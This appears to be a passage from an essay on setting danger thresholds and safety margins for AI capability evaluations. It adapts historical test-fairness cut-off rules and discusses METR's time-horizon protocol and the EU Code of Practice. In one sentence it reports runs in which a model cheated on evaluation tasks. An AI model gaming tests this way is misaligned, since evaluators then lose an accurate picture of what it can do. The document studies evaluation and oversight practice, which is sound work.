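An evaluator can also change the cut-off at which a score triggers a decision, without changing the test or the scores. A buyer may consider only models above a minimum score, and a developer or government may require extra safeguards for models above a danger threshold. If the test underpredicts a class of models, a lower cut-off for that class can compensate. *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection*, a nontechnical 1973 account, points out that people can use a biased test fairly and an unbiased test unfairly.

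Around that time, researchers studying college admissions and hiring proposed several rules for setting fair cut-offs, but the rules contradict one another. Some researchers suggested resolving the conflict by weighting each kind of error by how much harm it does, and this approach works well for danger thresholds.

### Five rules for a fair cut-off

Suppose an employer wants to hire people whose job performance Y will be at least y*. For each group of applicants, the employer picks a cut-off c and hires everyone whose test score X is at least c. Each of the five rules requires a different quantity to be equal across groups. In the first rule, a and b are the intercept and slope of the group's own regression line.

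| Rule | Equal in every group | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary's regression rule | a + bc | Predicted performance of a person exactly at the cut-off |
| Einhorn and Bass's equal risk | P(Y ≥ y* given X = c) | Chance that a person exactly at the cut-off succeeds |
| Thorndike's constant ratio | P(X ≥ c) / P(Y ≥ y*) | Number hired, divided by the number who would succeed |
| Cole's conditional probability | P(X ≥ c given Y ≥ y*) | Share of potentially successful applicants who are hired |
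| Linn's equal probability | P(Y ≥ y* given X ≥ c) | Share of those hired who succeed |

*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces the history of these rules. Cleary asked whether the test was biased, while Thorndike, Cole and Linn asked whether an institution was using it fairly. Linn described the last rule without recommending it.

In *Bias in Selection*, Cole compared the other four rules on invented pools of 100 minority and 400 majority applicants competing for 100 places. In the first pool, minority applicants scored a full standard deviation lower on average but would succeed just as often, so a common prediction line would underpredict their performance. All four rules set the minority cut-off one standard deviation lower and took 20 percent of each group. Linn's rule would give the same result, because the groups differ only by that shift in scores.

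The rules disagree when one group would succeed more often than the other. In Cole's second pool, one regression line fits both groups, but 50 percent of majority applicants and 31 percent of minority applicants would succeed. The rules then select these shares, with the figures for Linn's rule calculated from the same assumptions:

| Rule | Minority applicants selected | Majority applicants selected |
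|---|---|---|
| Linn | about 3% | about 24% |
| Cleary, and Einhorn and Bass | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Thorndike | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Cole | 16.4% | 20.9% |

Cole objected that the regression and equal-risk rules favor the institution over the applicants. If a test predicts poorly for one group, both rules make it harder for that group to get in. In another of the invented pools, no minority applicants were selected under either rule, although 15.9 percent of them would have succeeded. Cole's own rule avoids this with a modest drop in the success rate among those selected, from 88 to 81 percent in the worst case.

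Old and new AI models almost certainly differ in how many of them are dangerous, so the five rules would also give different danger thresholds. An evaluator who knows how far a test underpredicts a class therefore still has to decide what the threshold should achieve before setting it.

### The same rule applied to failures

In March 1976, the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to fair selection. In the lead article, Petersen and Novick objected that each rule considers only one side of the decision. If fairness requires a certain balance between selection and success, it should require the same balance between rejection and failure. The two requirements usually conflict, as this example for Thorndike's rule shows:

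| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed | 60% | 30% |
| Selected | 30% | 15% |
| Selected / would succeed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Would fail | 40% | 70% |
| Rejected | 70% | 85% |
| Rejected / would fail | 1.75 | 1.21 |

The employer treats the groups equally when judged by selections but is harder on group 1 when judged by rejections. As Hutchinson and Mitchell report, Petersen and Novick showed that both ratios can be equal across the two groups only if the groups succeed at the same rate or the employer selects exactly as many people from each group as would succeed.

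*Definition and measurement of selection bias*, a later review, also calls Thorndike's rule inherently inconsistent and proposes comparing differences instead of ratios. In the example, the share selected is 30 points below the share who would succeed in group 1, and 15 points below it in group 2. The share rejected exceeds the share who would fail by the same 30 and 15 points, so comparing rejections with failures leads to the same conclusion. Using differences makes Thorndike's idea consistent, but doesn't show that it is better than Cole's or Linn's.

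Cole's and Linn's rules also have counterparts for failures. Petersen and Novick thought an employer could satisfy both a rule and its counterpart only in unusual circumstances. Hutchinson and Mitchell found a flaw in that argument, because Cole's rule and its counterpart can both hold even if the groups succeed at different rates. In practice, though, an employer who can adjust only one cut-off per group will rarely satisfy both.

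Machine learning researchers faced the same problem forty years later. Cole's rule was reintroduced in 2016 as "equality of opportunity", and Linn's is now called "predictive parity". The same conflicts arose, most famously in the 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The example above shows why such disputes are hard to settle. Suppose the employer has a better test. In each group, it selects 80 percent of the people who would succeed, and 80 percent of the people it selects do succeed. This satisfies both Cole's and Linn's rules, but the employer has also selected 30 percent of the people who would fail in group 1 and only 9 percent of the people who would fail in group 2.

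### Putting a cost on each error

Petersen and Novick wanted to replace the search for a fair rule with an explicit statement of how good or bad each outcome is. Gross and Su had published a model of this kind in 1975, and Petersen (1976), in *An Expected Utility Model for "Optimal" Selection*, worked out its mathematics. The institution assigns a value, or utility, to each of four outcomes: selecting someone who succeeds, selecting someone who fails, rejecting someone who would have succeeded, and rejecting someone who would have failed. For each applicant, it then makes the decision with the highest expected utility. A college that especially wants to avoid rejecting capable students from a disadvantaged group can assign a larger loss to that outcome.

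Research on mathematical definitions of test fairness largely stopped after 1976. In 2001 Cole wrote that it had produced no generally agreed method for deciding whether a test is fair. Assigning utilities to outcomes makes the disagreement explicit but doesn't resolve it, because someone still has to decide how much more one group's lost opportunities matter than another's.

Danger thresholds largely avoid this difficulty. A dangerous model does the same harm whatever its class, so the evaluator can weigh errors the same way for every class. Safeguards should then be required at the same probability of danger for all classes. This is Einhorn and Bass's equal-risk rule. Cole criticized the rule for neglecting applicants, but models have no comparable claim to an opportunity.

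### A danger threshold for two classes of models

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, M the cost of missing a dangerous model, and F the cost of a false alarm, meaning unnecessary safeguards on a safe one. Clearing the model costs pM on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p)F. The evaluator should therefore flag it when

p ≥ F / (F + M)

If missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as flagging a safe one, the evaluator should flag every model with at least a 10 percent chance of being dangerous.

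In the earlier worked example, class A follows the line Y = 10 + 0.8X and class B follows Y = 22 + 0.8X. Let Y now measure how much a model can help an attacker, and suppose that a model is dangerous if Y is 80 or more. If actual outcomes scatter around each line with a standard deviation of 10, the chance of danger reaches 10 percent when the predicted outcome is 1.28 standard deviations below 80, or 67.2. The cut-offs are

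class A: (67.2 − 10) / 0.8 = 71.5

class B: (67.2 − 22) / 0.8 = 56.5

Suppose the evaluator uses a threshold of 71.5 for both classes, perhaps because most of the earlier data came from class A. A class B model that scores 70 then passes despite a 42 percent chance of being dangerous, compared with 8 percent for a class A model with the same score.

The next table shows the total penalty at different cut-offs for 1,000 models in each class. As before, average scores are 60 in class A and 50 in class B, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. About 43 of the class A models and 80 of the class B models are dangerous. Each false alarm adds 1 to the penalty and each miss adds 9, and the totals are rounded to the nearest ten.

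| Cut-off for class A | Cut-off for class B | Cost for class A | Cost for class B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71.5 | 71.5 | 260 | 640 | 900 |
| 64.7 | 64.7 | 340 | 510 | 850 |
| 56.5 | 56.5 | 600 | 390 | 990 |
| 71.5 | 56.5 | 260 | 390 | 650 |

With a shared cut-off of 71.5, testing class B models barely reduces the cost below the 720 that would result from clearing them all without a test. Lowering the shared cut-off to 56.5 fixes the problem for class B but causes so many false alarms in class A that the total cost rises. The best shared cut-off is about 64.7, the value given by the common line, and it still costs 30 percent more than separate cut-offs.

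The separate cut-offs do not satisfy Cole's rule, because they catch 73 percent of the dangerous models in class B but 58 percent of those in class A. To equalize these shares, the evaluator would have to move at least one cut-off away from the position that minimizes total harm and expense, for the sake of treating two classes of software alike.

People will disagree about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the evaluator should flag models at a 1 percent chance of danger, and the cut-offs fall to 58.4 and 43.4. They are still 15 points apart, because that distance depends only on the regression lines. An evaluator and a developer who disagree about the ratio can therefore agree on how much lower the cut-off for class B should be. At a 1 percent threshold, however, the cut-offs depend heavily on the assumption that outcomes follow a bell curve far from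 the average, and a few dozen models are too few to confirm this.

Uncertainty about the lines should lower the cut-offs too. Suppose the evaluator has tested so few class B models that the height of their line has a standard error of 6 points. The total uncertainty about a new model's outcome is then √(10² + 6²) = 11.7 points instead of 10, and class B's cut-off falls from 56.5 to about 54. Petersen's full solution includes this uncertainty by using the whole range of outcomes that are plausible given the data.

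The calculation works whatever causes the gap between the lines. Even if measurement error produced the whole gap, class B models with a given score would be more dangerous on average than class A models with that score. The cause matters when conditions change. For example, a gap due to a token cap will shrink once the evaluator raises the cap.

An evaluator can't wait for attacks to happen, but might estimate Y from controlled trials with human users or from expensive retests of a few models in each class. Without either, the evaluator has no class-specific line and has to choose a safety margin, which is how far to lower the threshold to allow for capability that the test did not show.

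### How METR proposed to size a safety margin

In March 2024, METR (2024) published an example protocol for testing whether a model could cause serious harm by acting autonomously. It sorts tasks into seven levels by the time they take a person, each level covering tasks about four times as long as those in the level below. The evaluator averages the success rate within each level, adds up the averages to get a total L, and converts it into a time horizon in hours:

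H = 4^L / 60

One of METR's example models succeeds on 100, 94, 80, 50 and 10 percent of tasks at the first five levels and fails every task at higher levels. Its L is 3.34 and its time horizon is 1.7 hours. METR's later time horizons come from a fitted curve instead.

The evaluator then raises the score to allow for later improvements, such as better elicitation or further training, and compares the adjusted score with the threshold. Because the time horizon grows exponentially with L, adding a fixed amount to L multiplies the horizon. For example, if better elicitation could add half a level, a model with a measured horizon of 40 minutes would have an adjusted horizon of 80 minutes. The measured horizon is below a one-hour threshold, but the adjusted horizon is above it, so the model fails.

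METR's protocol also accounts for chance. If a developer needs to be 95 percent confident that a model is below the threshold, and the confidence interval includes the threshold, the developer has to run more tests or treat the model as above it. This rule doesn't protect against an elicitation gap.

METR had no general threshold it felt able to defend, so it did not recommend one. It offered only what it called a very conservative bound. It thought a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in scale.

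In a companion study, METR (2024) tried to find out how large the margin should be. It wanted the margin to cover improvements by the developer before the next evaluation and improvements by outsiders, particularly if they stole the model. METR tested agents built on successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. According to the news aggregator PulseAugur, OpenAI's post-training, the stage after a model's basic training on large amounts of text, raised agents' success rate by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. PulseAugur also reports that METR's further changes to prompts and tools brought smaller gains that were not statistically significant.

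These results suggest that an evaluator who tests a model early in its development needs a much larger margin than one who tests the finished model, but they don't give a reliable size for either margin. METR warns in its overview of its resources that the tasks may have been at just the right difficulty for GPT-4 agents, which would exaggerate the effect of the improvements. METR also thought that people with access to the model's weights could probably achieve much more than it had. The models are long out of date, and the study did not compare classes of models.

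Researchers also tried to express such gains in a common unit. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* explains one such unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would need to multiply training compute for the same improvement. If a new tool improves a model as much as training it with five times the compute would, the tool's compute-equivalent gain is 5. A developer could then set one margin to cover both better elicitation and larger training runs. The write-up describes its forecasts as containing much guesswork.

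By late 2025, METR was relying more on direct checks and forecasts. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, then looked for reasons this might be far too low. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting runs where the model cheated raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. OpenAI's own harness seemed to do worse than METR's, and tokens beyond 5 million per attempt made only a modest difference. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, though METR did not verify this.

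Removing the faulty tasks raised the estimates for both the new model and the older GPT-5 by about 28 percent, so the faults had lowered both scores about equally. Any evaluator who repairs a test can make the same comparison. If the repair raises one class's scores much more than another's, that is a reason to use different margins for them.

To set the margin, METR projected how far OpenAI's models might improve over the next six months. It used the 97.5th percentile of that projection, 13 hours 25 minutes, which was five times the measured horizon. Other reasonable projections also stayed below 20 hours, a level METR still considered too low for the catastrophic risks it was assessing. The margin covers future progress and statistical uncertainty, but does not separately account for an elicitation gap. METR justified this omission partly by its experience that agents rarely perform as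 well in the real world as on benchmarks.

### What company policies and the EU Code require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of twelve AI developers as of December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, and seven of those (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon) also committed to eliciting a model's full capabilities. The other two, Magic and xAI, did not, although both relied on numerical benchmark results more heavily than most of the others. Numerical thresholds are especially vulnerable to poor elicitation because a low score directly determines the decision.

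Most of the thresholds are descriptions rather than numbers. One of Anthropic's, for example, concerned whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. A developer cannot lower such a threshold by 15 points, so it can only lower the score that it treats as a warning sign on the tests it uses to judge whether the model fits the description.

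Developers revise these policies often. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, listed policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), and all the versions listed dated from between April and September of that year. The institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what developers reported about elicitation. Its examples include flexible token limits in hacking tests, and five attempts at each question in biological and chemical weapons tests.

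The European Union has more detailed rules in a code of practice for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Following the code is optional, because developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission is due to start enforcing them in August 2026.

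The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits developers who sign it to elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could. The elicitation must also match how people are expected to use the model, including the harness and tools. Evaluators must have enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and enough engineers to fix software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

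Signatories must also apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and describe it in a report to the EU's AI Office before they release the model. The margin must allow for under-elicitation, improvements after the test and safeguards that might fail. It must also reflect how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. The code doesn't mention model classes, but this last requirement arguably gives regulators a basis for asking about them. If a developer's tests have repeatedly underrated its reasoning models, a margin based on its average error across all models would be too small for its next reasoning model.

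The code gives no number or formula for the margin. METR (2025) outlines a sample policy to show how a developer might meet the code's requirements, but the outline lists only "appropriate safety margins".

Underprediction could be a particular problem under the code's rules for "similarly safe or safer" models. A developer can skip some requirements, including outside evaluation, if a new model resembles an earlier one whose risks were acceptable. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks. Suppose the earlier model is in class A, the new one is in class B, and both score 65. Based on the lines in the worked example, the earlier model has a 4 percent chance of being dangerous and the new one has a 27 percent chance. To be as safe as the earlier model, the new one would have to score 50 or less.

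The code partly protects against this. It requires that the developer know of no difference between the models that would materially increase the risk, and that it include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors. But a developer could overlook the problem in good faith if it doesn't know that its benchmark underrates the new class. The safest course is to run both models with larger token budgets and in several harnesses before treating equal scores as evidence of equal risk.

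### When a margin is too wide

Too wide a margin can do more harm than good because it adds false alarms. In the worked example, lowering class B's cut-off by another 10 points, from 56.5 to 46.5, would catch about 19 more dangerous models per thousand and cause about 360 more false alarms. If a miss is as bad as nine false alarms, the combined harm from class B's misses and false alarms rises from the equivalent of 390 false alarms to 580. The wider margin would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

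False alarms can delay useful products, restrict legitimate research and use up time that reviewers need for dangerous models. If nearly every model crosses the threshold, the test no longer helps anyone decide which ones need the most attention. The EU code therefore says that scrutiny of a model should be proportionate to its risks.

Evaluators can also correct for the same problem twice. Suppose a retest with a larger token budget raises every class B score by 15 points, which puts class B on class A's line. If the evaluator keeps the old class B cut-off of 56.5, a model that scores 56.5 on the retest has a 0.7 percent chance of being dangerous instead of 10 percent. METR's elicitation procedure creates a similar risk, because it repairs spurious failures before the evaluator adds a margin.

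The right margin depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. METR's 2024 protocol recommends very cautious thresholds partly because the first response can be to pause and test more thoroughly, which costs less than immediately adding safeguards against a risk that may not exist. Suppose a retest costs a tenth as much as the safeguards and reliably shows whether the risk is real. A miss is then 90 times as bad as a false alarm, and the thresholds for the first test should fall to about 59 for class A and 44 for class B. The evaluator would retest 54 percent of class A models and 73 percent of class B models, but only those whose risk the retest confirmed would need safeguards.

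METR acknowledges that, under this approach, a developer whose model has just crossed a threshold has a strong incentive to design the next test so that the model passes. It proposes that independent experts examine the new test and its results. The developer could also commit to the design of the second test before running the first.
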